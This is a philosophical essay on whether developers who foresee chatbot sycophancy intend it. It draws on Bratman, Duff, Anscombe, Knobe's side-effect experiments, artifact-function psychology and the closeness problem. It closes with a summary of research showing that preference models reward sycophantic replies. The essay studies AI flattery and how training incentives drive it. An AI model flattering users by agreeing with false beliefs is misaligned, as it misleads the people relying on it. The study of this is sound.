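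Suppose Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He now has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. His other plans rule out some options. For instance, he can't take the afternoon limousine if he intends to meet an old friend that afternoon. His intentions also guide his efforts. If he plans to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, he will normally at least try to get one.

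The two pilots differ in all these respects. The terror bomber has to find out when the school is full. If his commander suggests moving the raid to midnight, when the classrooms will be empty, he has to object or give up his plan. If he learns on the way that the children have moved to another building, he will change course. The tactical bomber doesn't need to know the school's timetable. He can gladly agree to fly at midnight, and he will head for the factory wherever the children are.

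### The test of failure

The legal philosopher Antony Duff proposes a quicker test in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990). Under this test, an agent intended an expected effect if the action would have been a failure had the effect not occurred.

Duff gives the example of Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to help his Fenian friends escape and killed twelve people living nearby. A court convicted him of murder, reasoning that he must have known the bomb was likely to kill. Duff thinks that if Barrett was certain people would die, he was fully responsible for their deaths. But he did not intend them. If everyone had survived, the bomb would still have done what Barrett planted it to do, whereas he would have failed if the wall had stayed up.

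The test also separates intending an effect from wanting it. Suppose a teacher gives an essay a failing mark because it deserves one, and is pleased that the mark will hurt the student. If the student does not mind, the teacher may be disappointed, but the marking has not failed. On Duff's view, the hurt is a welcome side effect. Likewise, a company could be glad of the extra business that flattery brings without having intended the flattery.

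Duff argues that the test covers a person's means as well as his ultimate aims, as long as we apply it in light of what he believed when he acted. He considers a swindler who writes to a stranger pretending to be a poor widow. The stranger sees through the letter but sends money anyway. The swindler obviously intended to deceive the stranger, even though his success turned out not to require it. The test gives this result because he believed he would get the money only through deception, so he would have expected to fail without it.

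Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) gives a similar criterion. A person does one thing in order to bring about another only if they would treat "that won't happen if you do this" as incompatible with their intention.

### A developer who expects flattery

Suppose a team is building an assistant that gives people clear, friendly advice. Trials show that it sometimes flatters them, and the team reluctantly releases it anyway.

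The team is working on how to make the advice clear, and perhaps on how to reduce the flattery. Nobody is working out how to make the model flatter people. That alone proves little about whether the team intends the flattery, because a team that wanted flattery and already had it would have nothing to work out. We also need to ask what the team would do if it were unsure whether the model would flatter people.

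Suppose an engineer finds training examples that would make the model more candid without making it less clear or friendly. A team that intended the model to flatter people would have to reject the examples or change its plans, while a team that only foresaw the flattery would face no such conflict. The second team might still reject the examples because retraining would delay the release by a month, but it would accept them if retraining took an afternoon.

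After the release, an unrelated update halves the rate of flattery, and the engineers make no effort to bring it back. If the update had muddled the advice instead, they would have looked for the cause and tried to reverse the change.

To apply Duff's failure test, suppose the released assistant never flatters anyone, although the trials suggested it would. The team's plan has not failed, and has gone better than anyone expected. By this test and Bratman's three marks, the team foresaw flattery but did not intend it.

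The answer changes if the plan depends on flattery. Another company wants more of its users to come back each week. Its staff believe that people return to an assistant that agrees with them, so they give user approval more weight in training to make the model more agreeable. They have had to work out how to produce flattery. They would turn down the candid examples even if using them took no extra time or money, and they would investigate if the flattery declined, because they would expect to miss their target without it. They intend the flattery as a means, even if they dislike it.

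Many real companies may fall somewhere in between. A company may want high ratings and not mind how the model earns them, while knowing that flattery earns some of them. If it believes that honest answers could do as well, it can regard the flattery as dispensable. If it believes that it cannot reach its target without flattery, it is like the swindler with the letter, and intends the flattery even if the ratings later turn out to have another source. So two companies could release identical models, expect the same amount of flattery and differ in whether they intended it. (A critic might reply that pleasing people by agreeing with them just *is* flattery, so nobody could intend one without the other. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness.)

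### The case for a wider notion of intention

Some philosophers would say that the first team intended the flattery too. In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick thought it best, for exact moral and legal discussion, to count as intended "all the consequences of an act that are foreseen as certain or probable." He argued that people can't evade responsibility for a harm they foresaw by pleading that they didn't desire it. He added that the undesired accompaniments of what we want are "clearly chosen or willed by us." The team compared releasing the assistant, flattery included, with not releasing it, and chose to release it.

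Sidgwick is right about responsibility, but people can be responsible for things they do not intend, including accidents they should have prevented. He also conceded that when people speak of an act's intention, they usually mean its desired consequences. He recommended using the word more widely in discussions where we need to decide what people are responsible for, and we do not need to decide that to know what a fan is for.

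Using "intend" to cover everything we foresee has awkward results even in ethics. In *The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe*, Cavanaugh (2015) uses a case from Bernard Williams to explain why Anscombe opposed Sidgwick. Soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners. Their captain offers to free nineteen of them if a visitor called Jim will shoot one. Jim knows that all twenty will die if he refuses. On the wider use of "intend", Jim would intend twenty deaths by refusing to commit a murder. It is more natural to say that he foresees the deaths and intends only to avoid killing anyone.

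Jeremy Bentham counted some foreseen effects as intentional. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he calls a consequence *directly* intentional when the prospect of producing it was among the causes that led the person to act. It is *obliquely* intentional when the person foresaw it as likely, but the prospect was not among those causes. His example is Sir Walter Tyrrel, whose arrow killed King William II of England on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel aimed at the stag and shot despite seeing that he was just as likely to hit the king, the king's death was obliquely intentional. It was directly intentional if he killed the king as a means of robbing him.

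Lawyers later took up Bentham's term, and a defender of the second premise could use it to say that developers obliquely intend the flattery they expect. But the defender would then have to show that oblique intentions can give an artifact a function. Artiga's requirement that functions help to explain why an artifact exists counts against this, because an oblique intention, by definition, does not explain why the designer acted. The hum of a laptop's fan is only obliquely intentional because the prospect of humming did not lead engineers to put the fan there.

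In 1970, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave a more formal argument, which Duff quotes. Suppose a rational person acts with the intention of bringing about *p*, and believes that by bringing about *p* he will bring about both *p* and *q*. According to Chisholm's "principle of the diffusiveness of intention," he acts with the intention of bringing about *p and q*. By this principle, a hunter who means to kill a stag, and knows that doing so will also kill the king, intends the death of the stag and the death of the king. The argument has some force, because the hunter sees no possible outcome in which he carries out his intention and the king survives.

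Even so, Chisholm claims less than Sidgwick. As Boyle and Sullivan (1977) point out in *The diffusiveness of intention principle*, Sidgwick's hunter intends the king's death, while Chisholm's intends the combination and not the king's death by itself. Chisholm's principle supports the second premise only if we add that anyone who intends a combination intends each part of it. That is normally true. If I intend to buy bread and milk, I intend to buy milk, and if I come home without it, I have partly failed. But the hunter has not partly failed if the arrow kills the stag and misses the king. This suggests that he never intended the combination in the way I intend to buy bread and milk.

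Boyle and Sullivan offer the counterexample of someone with an injured knee who walks across a stage expecting to limp, but tries at every step not to. It would be strange to say that she intends to cross the stage and limp. A developer who expects some flattery but instructs the model to be candid is in much the same position. Duff suggests a better description of such cases. Barrett intended to explode a bomb *despite* the fact that it would cause death, but he did not intend to explode it *and* cause death. "Despite" conveys that he knew about the deaths and went ahead, without suggesting that he was trying to cause them.

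### Choosing a package

Sidgwick's remark that we choose the unwanted accompaniments of our acts leads to a better argument for the second premise. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, presents it as a puzzle about three plausible claims:

1. A rational person can foresee an important side effect of an action without intending it.
2. A rational person who takes a side effect into account and then decides to act decides to bring about the side effect too.
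3. People intend whatever they decide to do.

At least one of these claims must be false. If the second and third are true, a team that discussed the flattery and then approved the release intended the flattery.

Gilbert Harman avoided this conclusion by denying the second claim. He thought that decisions should be simple, to save mental effort, and that we can believe side effects will happen without including them in what we decide. Rozeboom replies with the case of a father who can't both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. The father decides to go to the interview, but finds the choice so uncomfortable that he treats leaving the child at school as something that will happen rather than something he is deciding. He hasn't really settled what to do. To settle it, he would have to become willing to accept leaving the child there, an attitude that Hector-Neri Castañeda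 called "deliberate toleration." Castañeda counted what we deliberately tolerate as part of what we intend, although Rozeboom suspects that he had in mind what we do intentionally.

Bratman argues that people can choose a whole scenario without intending everything in it. When we deliberate, he says, we should compare complete scenarios, including their bad effects. Otherwise we might set aside each bad effect as we notice it and never weigh them together. A family that buys a house under a flight path chooses the noise along with the house, without intending it. They don't plan to keep the aircraft coming, and they won't feel cheated if the airport closes. Similarly, the tactical bomber chooses a scenario in which children die, but he doesn't plan to kill them.

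Rozeboom agrees with this reply but finds two gaps in it. First, a person could avoid ignoring the costs simply by believing that the package contains them, so Bratman has not shown why the decision must include them. Second, Bratman explains what keeps a side effect out of the intention by saying that people sometimes have personal policies that conflict with intending it, such as a pilot's policy of never aiming at civilians. Someone with no such policy would then seem to have no reason not to intend the whole package. This matters for AI companies because some may have no policy on flattery and simply be indifferent to it.

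Rozeboom's repair is that people assign an end to each option while still considering it. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to ask for a day off to watch her son march in a parade. She provisionally intends to ask *in order to see him march*, if she decides to ask. She may notice that her request would also distract her supervisor from her colleagues' poor work, and even be glad of this, but it is not the end she has given to asking. If she then decides to ask, her intention keeps the same end, and the distraction remains a side effect.

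This explanation handles the indifferent company better than Bratman's does. The company's intention depends on the end its staff assigned to the model's release when they were considering it. Flattery can be outside that end even if the staff have no policy against it. If they recommended the release because flattery would bring users back, flattery was part of the plan from the start.

### The man at the pump

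In Anscombe's best-known example, a man pumps water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone has put a deadly poison in the source. Suppose the man knows this. When asked why he is poisoning the household, he says he didn't care about that; he wanted his pay and was only doing his usual job.

For Anscombe, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. (The answer may be "for no particular reason.") The man has a reason for pumping but offers none for poisoning anyone. If he is telling the truth, he does not poison the household intentionally. In a passage Cavanaugh quotes, Anscombe calls such effects voluntary but not intentional. The agent knew they would accompany what he was doing and could have prevented them by giving it up. A developer who knowingly accepts an effect is in a very similar position.

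Anscombe rejects the idea that anyone can simply choose to have innocent intentions. The man could tell himself, as he works the handle, that he means to earn his living and not to poison anybody, but in her view an intention is not an inner act that accompanies the pumping and that he can direct wherever he likes. Murphy (2013) notes in *The Principle of Double Effect* that Blaise Pascal mocked a similar idea in the seventeenth century, and quotes Anscombe's remark that it is nonsense to deny intending "the means you take to your chosen end."

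She shows what this involves by changing the example so that pumping is not the man's usual job and the poisoner has hired him to pump the poisoned water. He can still say truthfully that he doesn't care whether anyone dies and only wants the money. But he earns the money by pumping poisoned water, so he cannot deny that he intends to pump it. The two men differ in the job each has agreed to do, even if their thoughts and movements are the same.

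A company's statement that it never intended its model to flatter people may be true, but saying so doesn't make it true. OpenAI called sycophancy an unintended side effect. That would be false if its staff had given user approval more weight in order to make the model flatter people, and true if they had merely been careless. Outsiders can look for evidence in the targets staff were working towards and their reasons for rejecting possible fixes. Records from the time of the decision are better evidence than later explanations, since the failure test depends on what people believed when they acted.

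### Doing something intentionally

It would still be odd to say that the man at the pump poisoned the household *unintentionally*, as if by accident. Bratman holds that the tactical bomber does not intend to kill the children, but he does not deny that the bomber kills them intentionally. Duff explains how someone can kill intentionally without intending to kill. People intend only the effects they act in order to bring about, but they also intentionally bring about some side effects, those for which we can properly ask them to answer.

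Duff gives the example of walking across a snow-covered lawn. I know that I will leave footprints, but it would usually be odd to say that I mark the snow intentionally. It would not be odd if someone had asked me to leave the snow untouched, because I would then have had a reason not to walk there and could be asked to justify myself. In both cases I am only trying to cross the lawn. Experiments on how people use the word "intentionally" suggest that disapproval affects their judgements in a similar way.

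Foreseeing an effect is therefore not enough for intending it in the sense that intentionalists about artifacts need. Developers who release a model knowing that it will mislead people may mislead them intentionally in Duff's broader sense, because the harm was a reason against the release. But that sense is a poor basis for a theory of function. In that sense, fan makers make a laptop hum intentionally only if the noise bothers people. If every effect that designers brought about intentionally were a function, humming would be a function of the fan only when someone had a reason to object to it.

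## Why people call harmful side effects intentional

Duff's footprints suggest that we call a side effect intentional more readily when someone had a reason to object to it. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found something similar in two experiments, reported in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003). In the first, he gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories, chosen at random. In one story, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company's board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. In the other story, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care at all about helping it.

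Among those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the help said he helped it intentionally. Yet in both stories he expects the effect, is indifferent to it and acts only for profit.

Knobe then tried a military story on 42 other people. A lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill orders his squad to the top of it. In one version, the order moves soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, and 77% said that he put them there intentionally. In the other, it moves soldiers out of the line of fire, and 70% said that he did not do so intentionally.

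The chairman is much like a company that ships a product with a known flaw. He expects the harm and doesn't seek it, but goes ahead for another reason. Most people would probably say that a company intentionally misled users if it released a chatbot for the revenue, knowing that it would mislead them. But the chairman says he doesn't care about the harm, whereas OpenAI, for example, publicly discourages sycophancy. Knobe's stories don't show how people would judge a chairman who approved the programme reluctantly.

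### Repeating the experiment

FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies, lists two successful replications of the finding. One found a difference of 1.75 standard deviations between the two stories, compared with 1.45 in the original.

In *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (2026), Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder put a German translation of the chairman story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. 90.5% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and 7.5% said he helped it intentionally. The gap was wider than in nearly all earlier studies, most of which had used students or whoever was available.

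The gap was about 20 percentage points narrower among first-generation immigrants than among otherwise similar native Germans. It was about 11 points wider among people in managerial positions, although one might have expected them to sympathise with the chairman. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues suggest that managers may find it easier to see the decision from the chairman's point of view. If so, a manager's view of the case is even further from the idea that foreseeing an effect has the same significance whether the effect is good or bad.

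At least one study found no such asymmetry. In *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh gave each of 416 Iranian students one of 16 stories, with 26 students per story, and the asymmetry did not appear in any of them. Groups of 26 are small, but they should usually be large enough to reveal a gap as wide as Knobe's. The new stories or the wording of the question may explain this result, or the effect may be weaker in some cultures.

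### Intentional, but not his intention

Intentionalist theories ground functions in what designers *intend*, but people answer differently when asked about someone's *intention* than when asked whether he acted *intentionally*. In a follow-up study reported in *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, Knobe divided 63 people into four groups. Two groups read about the harm: 87% of one said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 29% of the other said that it was his intention to harm it. In the two groups that read about the helpful programme, 20% said that he helped the environment intentionally, and none said that it was his intention to help it.

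Each group had only about 16 people, so the percentages are rough. Hugh McCann later put both questions about the harm to the same people, on the same questionnaire. The gap grew, even though seeing both questions might have led people to make their answers consistent. Knobe and Burra (2006) report in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action* that 80% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and 12% said that it was his intention to harm it.

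Philosophers had noticed both patterns before anyone ran an experiment. Knobe credits Gilbert Harman (1976) with the idea that our attitude towards a side effect influences whether we think someone produced it intentionally. According to Knobe and Burra, the claim that people can do something intentionally without having an intention to do it also goes back to Harman, and to Bratman's work on planning.

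A third question is whether harming the environment was the chairman's *aim*. Knobe did not ask this, and the story gives little reason to answer yes, since the chairman says he just wants profit. In the closest test, Knobe asked 77 people to rate how a sentence sounded, from −3 (wrong) to +3 (right). "The chairman harmed the environment in order to increase profits" averaged 0.6, and the same sentence with "helped" averaged −1.

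Taken literally, the first sentence describes the harm as a means to profit. But by Duff's failure test the harm was not a means, because the programme would have been just as profitable without it. People may have understood the sentence more loosely, as saying that the chairman ran a harmful programme to make money. That reading alone can't explain the difference in scores, because the chairman in the other story also ran a helpful programme to make money. In any case, 0.6 is not far above the midpoint, and the sentence gives profit as the aim.

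The argument's second premise is that designers who knowingly accept an effect intend it. Ordinary speech supports a different claim, that people who knowingly accept a *harmful* effect bring it about intentionally. Most people asked about the chairman's intention say he had no intention to harm anything. So a defender of the premise can't rely on how people talk.

### Why harm makes a difference

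One explanation is that blame distorts people's judgement: they are annoyed with the chairman, so they describe what he did in the most damning terms they can. In Knobe's original experiments, people rated the agents in the harmful stories 4.8 out of 6 for blame, but rated those in the helpful stories only 1.4 for praise. The more blame or praise they gave, the more likely they were to call the effect intentional.

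This correlation doesn't show which judgement comes first, since people may blame the chairman more *because* they think he acted intentionally. In the German survey, the 110 respondents who denied that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally still gave him an average of 3.7 for blame, on a scale from 1 to 6. They evidently felt able to blame him without calling the harm intentional.

There is also evidence against explaining the effect by emotion. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region crucial for processing such emotional responses, show the same effect. Knobe and Burra also object that if anger at the chairman leads people to say that he acted "intentionally," it is unclear why it doesn't also lead them to say that harming the environment was his "intention."

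Fred Adams and Annie Steadman think people call the harm intentional, whatever they believe about the chairman's state of mind, because denying it would sound like excusing him. Knobe devised his "in order to" test to answer this. Saying that a sentence sounds wrong does not excuse the chairman, yet the difference between harm and help remained. Knobe and Burra's objection also applies here, because "it was not his intention" sounds like an excuse too, and people are willing to say it.

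The participants may also have been answering different questions. According to *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries* (2020), which reports four experiments, people take a question about intentional helping literally but not one about intentional harming. If so, the percentages for harm and help measure different things, and we can learn less from them about the concept of intentional action than it seems.

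Knobe came to think that moral considerations are part of the concept of acting intentionally. On this view, we use "intention" to describe and predict what people do, but "intentionally" partly to decide whether they deserve praise or blame, so it is no mistake to apply the second word differently to good and bad effects. People are also more inclined to say that someone *knew* about an effect when it violates a norm, as Maćkiewicz, Kuś and colleagues (2022) explain in *Epistemic Side-Effect Effect*, which suggests that norms influence more than the use of "intentionally". *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect?* (2026) disputes the view, held by some researchers, that this pattern is a mistake that careful thought would remove. It uses experiments designed to reduce mistakes, for example by presenting the harmful and helpful stories side by side.

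In a later version of the view, which Knobe developed with Dean Pettit, people compare the agent's attitude with the one they would expect him to have. We expect a decent person to be reluctant to harm the environment and at least somewhat keen to help it. An indifferent chairman is therefore more willing to harm it than he should be, and less willing to help it. *What is the cognitive basis of the side-effect effect?* tested this explanation against three others, based on blame, how unexpected the effect was, and whether it broke a rule about what people ought to do. Shifts in the attitude people expect by default explained the judgements best. The effect also appeared with some norms about what people usually do, which suggests that morality is not essential to it.

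Other researchers think that participants don't believe the chairman when he says he doesn't care about the environment. *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (2010), which argues against the idea that blame distorts these judgements, describes him as "allegedly" having no desire for the harm. Participants might take his boast as a sign of hostility to the environment. But if most participants thought he secretly wanted the damage, more than 12% or 29% should have said that harming the environment was his intention.

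"Intentionally" may reflect blame, politeness, a norm or a lack of proper reluctance, but on any of these explanations we can't infer from it what the chairman was trying to achieve. For the question about function, that matters more than which explanation is correct.

### What people think artifacts are for

Psychologists have separately studied how people decide what an object is for. Kelemen and Carey (2007), in *The Essence of Artifacts*, argue that adults take the design stance, which means that adults think of an artifact as something a designer created to fulfil a function, and use that function to explain its other properties. A coffee mug is closed at the bottom and open at the top because someone designed it to hold coffee. Those features also make it a good pencil holder, but holding pencils is not why it exists.

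In a 1999 study by Kelemen, adults and children aged four and five heard about unfamiliar objects designed for one purpose, such as squeezing lemons. The designer then gave the object to someone who used it for something else, such as picking up snails. The new use was accidental in some versions and deliberate in others, and it happened either once or many times. In every version, both adults and children tended to say that the object was for what its designer had intended.

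Matan and Carey (2001), in *Developmental changes within the core of artifact concepts*, asked instead how people decide what kind of thing an object is. Adults call an object a teapot, not a watering can, when one person made it for brewing tea and another now uses it to water flowers.

Children seem to learn this way of thinking. Matan and Carey asked children whether a disc that one person made to eat from and another threw in the park was a plate or a frisbee. Four-year-olds answered at or near chance, while six-year-olds answered as adults do. Three-year-olds in a later study by Kelemen were also at chance. But even three-year-olds can sometimes rely too heavily on what a designer intended. Some chose a fluffy object over a pestle for crushing biscuits because researchers told them it was made for the job.

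The evidence about adults is mixed. Tim German and Susan Johnson told people about objects that one person had made for one purpose and a new owner deliberately used for another. They asked what each object was "really for." At first, most adults chose the designer's purpose in half of the cases or fewer. Kelemen and Carey suspect a problem with the examples, but the result also fits Preston's argument for users' purposes.

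However, that dispute is between two people's purposes. German, Truxaw and Defeyter (2007) argue in *The Role of Information in Representing Artificial Kinds* that we work out functions partly from our understanding of people who create and use artifacts to fulfil their goals. An effect that fulfils nobody's goals would have no obvious place in such reasoning.

### An experiment on unwanted effects

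None of these experiments involved an effect that a designer foresaw and tolerated. The alternative to the designed function was always a use that someone found for the object, and Kelemen's stories described the results of that use as good. To learn whether people treat a tolerated effect as a function, researchers would have to combine Kelemen's question with Knobe's story.

Suppose participants read about a garden pump that waters a lawn and vibrates as it runs. In half of the stories the vibration drives away songbirds, and in the other half it drives away rats. Some participants learn that the designer chose the vibration for this purpose. Others learn that she expected the effect and went ahead, either without caring about it or with regret. The rest learn that she didn't expect it. Everyone then says what the pump is for, whether it would be faulty if it watered the lawn but didn't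 drive away the animals, and whether the designer drove the animals away intentionally.

If people think accepting an effect makes it a function, they should call it a function about as often when the designer accepted it as when she aimed at it. If only aims matter to them, they should deny that the pump is for driving away songbirds unless the designer wanted that, even if they say she drove the birds away intentionally. The most awkward result for intentionalists would be if people counted driving away songbirds as a function more often than driving away rats, even though the designer's attitude was the same. Disapproval would then be affecting judgements about the object as well as its designer.

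The question about faults is there because people sometimes use "for" as an accusation. An angry neighbour might say the pump is for annoying him without believing that a silent pump would be faulty.

The existing studies suggest that the second outcome is the most likely, because people generally assign functions based on goals and seldom say that the chairman had an intention to do harm. But this is a prediction, since those studies tested other questions.

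### "They built it to flatter"

Saying that a chatbot's makers "built it to flatter" is a stronger claim than saying that the company flattered its users intentionally, because "to flatter" describes a purpose. If the stronger claim is literally true, the makers aimed at flattery, and an intentionalist has good reason to count flattery among the chatbot's functions.

But people often reach such a conclusion by working backwards from what a thing does. Kelemen and Carey call this inference to the best explanation, and use it to explain an experiment by Barbara Malt and Eric Johnson. Participants read about a rubber sphere, pulled by dolphins, that someone had manufactured to carry people over water, but they refused to call it a boat. Kelemen and Carey think the participants probably couldn't believe anyone would design a boat like that when better designs were available.

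People also infer intentions from effects. Someone who notices that a chatbot reliably flatters people, and that they come back for more, may conclude that its makers wanted this. The inference works well for a mug's handle, which is rarely there by accident. It is much less reliable for a model, because training can produce habits that nobody chose, such as mentioning goblins. The claim that the makers wanted the flattery is therefore only as strong as the speaker's evidence about the company, and it doesn't become stronger when many people repeat it.

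Ordinary judgements carry some weight in deciding what counts as a function. Philosophers rely on them when they say that a fan is not for humming or that an amulet is for protection. If careful experiments showed that people regard accepted effects as functions, intentionalists would have to revise their theories or explain why people are mistaken. Even so, the experiments would not settle the question, because ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal," as Knobe says of his own experiments.

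## Side effects closely tied to what the designer aims at

The makers of a laptop fan want cooling and tolerate the hum, and the two are easy to separate because a silent fan would cool just as well. Flattery may be harder to separate from what a chatbot's developers want. Suppose they want users to approve of the model's answers, and users tend to approve when the model tells them they are right. Flattery then looks more like the spinning of the fan's blades than like its hum, because it helps produce the result the developers want.

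The best support so far for the second premise is that people intend the means they take to their ends, even means they dislike. If developers intend to win approval, and the model wins it through flattery, perhaps they intend the flattery too.

There are two ways to develop this thought. The first is that flattery *causes* approval, much as a bribe secures a favour, and that developers count on this. Whether that is true depends on what pleases users and what developers plan. The second is closeness, the idea that nobody could aim at pleasing people by agreeing with them without also aiming at flattery. Philosophers have argued about the problem of closeness for more than fifty years.

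### The man in the cave

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Philippa Foot describes a group of cave explorers who let a fat man lead the way out. He gets stuck in the mouth of the cave, trapping the others behind him as floodwater rises. The explorers have a stick of dynamite. In one version, the man's head is outside the cave, so he would survive if they left him alone.

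Suppose they blow him up and then explain that they foresaw his death but intended only to blow him into small pieces, or only to clear the exit. Foot thinks this explanation is ridiculous. She writes of a similar case that the two events are "much too close" for the doctrine of double effect to separate them, but admits that it is hard to say where to draw the line.

Jonathan Bennett made the problem harder with a variation on the terror bomber, described in *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993). The bomber wants to demoralise the enemy, and for that she only needs the civilians to *seem* dead until the war is over. If they miraculously came back to life afterwards, her plan would have worked just as well. So she could claim that she intended their seeming deaths and not their actual ones.

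*Plans and their Accomplishment* gives a case that requires no miracle. A magnate's hired gunman is told to sneak into a zoo at night and kill the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper. The gunman pleads that he intended to kill a mammal, and that it made no difference to him that the mammal was human. If we accept such narrow descriptions of what someone intends, the doctrine of double effect becomes "limitlessly permissive" (McMahan 1994, *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*), because almost anyone who does harm can name something just short of the harm that would have been enough for their purpose.

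Duff's failure test, under which an effect is intended only if the action would have failed without it, supports the claim of Bennett's bomber that she does not intend to kill. Anyone who uses the test to show that a developer does not intend flattery therefore has to explain why it does not also show that the bomber's claim is true.

This problem matters less for a theory of function than for the doctrine of double effect. Defenders of the doctrine must count the deaths as intended or lose their reason for condemning the bomber. An intentionalist about artifacts only has to say what things are for, and designers usually need the real effect, not a substitute. The designer of a guillotine could not say that it was for separating heads from bodies and that death was a side effect, because a guillotine whose victims survived would have failed. Still, intentionalists would be better off with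 a principle for deciding which effects are too close to the designer's aim to count as side effects.

### Causing and constituting

William FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, bases such a principle on the difference between causing something and constituting it. Moving a rook to a certain square may cause an opponent to sigh, but in that position, having the rook on that square constitutes checkmate. A player who understands the position and intends the move can call the sigh a side effect, but not the checkmate.

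On this account, a harm is too close to count as merely foreseen when the agent's means constitutes it. For a man to be in small pieces is for him to be dead, so the explorers can't intend the first and merely foresee the second. This holds even if they say they only meant to clear the exit, which doesn't constitute anyone's death, because they planned to clear it by blowing the man apart. The same reply applies if Bennett's bomber says she intends the civilians only to seem dead, because she plans to make them seem dead by blowing them up.

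The account has more trouble with an example that Warren Quinn credits to David Lewis. A bomber knows that enemy leaders, watching from a distance, will believe the city is destroyed as soon as they see the explosion above it, an instant before the explosion harms anyone below. His plan needs only the explosion, which causes the deaths but does not constitute them. Yet he seems no better than the other terror bombers.

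A chatbot that agrees with its users is not always being sycophantic, since users are often right. But when a user is wrong and needs to be told so, telling them they are right is an instance of sycophancy, not a cause of it. So a company that trained its model to agree with whatever people said could not defend itself by saying that it aimed only at agreement, just as the gunman can't defend himself by saying that he aimed only at a mammal.

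Approval is different because flattery can produce it, but so can correct and useful answers. On FitzPatrick's account, someone who intends a means also intends whatever that means constitutes. The account does not imply that someone who intends an end also intends every means that might produce it. It therefore applies to a developer who aims at agreement, but not to one who aims at approval and does not mind how the model gets it.

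It is also unclear that an effect becomes part of an artifact's function whenever the designer intends it. A paper shredder cuts documents into strips, and a sheet in strips is thereby useless for writing on. The shredder's makers can hardly say they merely foresaw this as a separate effect. But the shredder is for destroying documents, and making paper useless for writing on is not part of what it is for.

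### Involving people in a plan

Quinn tried to avoid relying on closeness by replacing the distinction between intended and foreseen harm with one between *direct* and *indirect* agency. Agency is direct when harm comes to people at least partly because the agent deliberately involves them in something in order to further a purpose through their involvement. It is indirect when the agent intends no such involvement for the victims, or when what the agent intends for them does not contribute to the harm. Quinn thought direct agency was harder to justify, though not always wrong.

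An agent can act directly even if the harm itself is not useful to them. Bennett's bomber acts directly because she involves civilians in an explosion in order to frighten their leaders, whether or not she needs them dead. Lewis's bomber also acts directly, because he aims to set off bombs over people's heads.

Fischer and colleagues test this with a series of counterexamples. In one, Lewis's bomber knows that an optical illusion will convince the leaders. His plane produces the illusion on its final approach, and the bombs then drop automatically. He no longer needs the explosion, so Quinn apparently has to call his agency indirect, even though it is no easier to justify.

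Another example concerns Jack, who wants to ask Mary for a date in the library while Sam is sitting there. He lures Sam to a coffeehouse by lying about the music there. He knows that drunk drivers are racing nearby and that one of them will hit Sam, and Sam dies. Jack's plan depends on Sam's going out, so he is a direct agent by Quinn's definition. But he only wants Sam to leave the library, and he foresees the death much as the tactical bomber foresees the deaths at the school.

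Jack's case matters most for AI developers. A company that earns money from conversations involves its users in them because their involvement furthers its purpose. If the conversations harmed users in a way that violated their rights, the company's conduct might count as direct agency even if the company neither wanted the harm nor relied on it. That could be a good reason to hold such companies to a high standard. But Quinn designed his distinction to avoid disputes about what people intend, so an intentionalist can't use it to show that a company intends to flatter.

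Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless defended a version of Quinn's principle in 2014. In *So Close, Yet So Far* (2015), they rejected several attempts to solve the closeness problem and concluded that it is probably intractable. Joshua Stuchlik replied in *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect* (2017). He responded to the objection at greater length in *The Closeness Problem* (2021), while acknowledging how hard it is to specify a criterion. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest form of the objection is a dilemma that nobody has solved.

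If Nelkin and Rickless are right, that is a problem for the doctrine of double effect, but it doesn't support the second premise. The argument that developers intend flattery because it is so close to approval is incomplete without a principle for deciding when an effect is close enough to count as intended.

Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, appeals to our shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action. By that standard, blowing to pieces a man who is blocking the way counts as killing him, even if the aim was only to clear the way. Training a model to agree with everybody would probably count as training it to flatter, but training it on users' ratings of its answers probably would not, unless it was common knowledge that high ratings mostly go to flattery.

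### What people prefer

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether people prefer flattering answers. They used 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. They had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. Then they fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. It predicted the choice correctly in 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing.

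No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

The researchers then collected 266 common misconceptions and studied how Claude 2's preference model scored replies to them. A preference model is a program that learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and its scores are used in further training. This one scored a sycophantic reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

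These sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts, and the raters could not look anything up. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how often a persuasive falsehood can win than of how often ordinary flattery does. The raters also did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so those who chose a sycophantic reply may simply have believed it.

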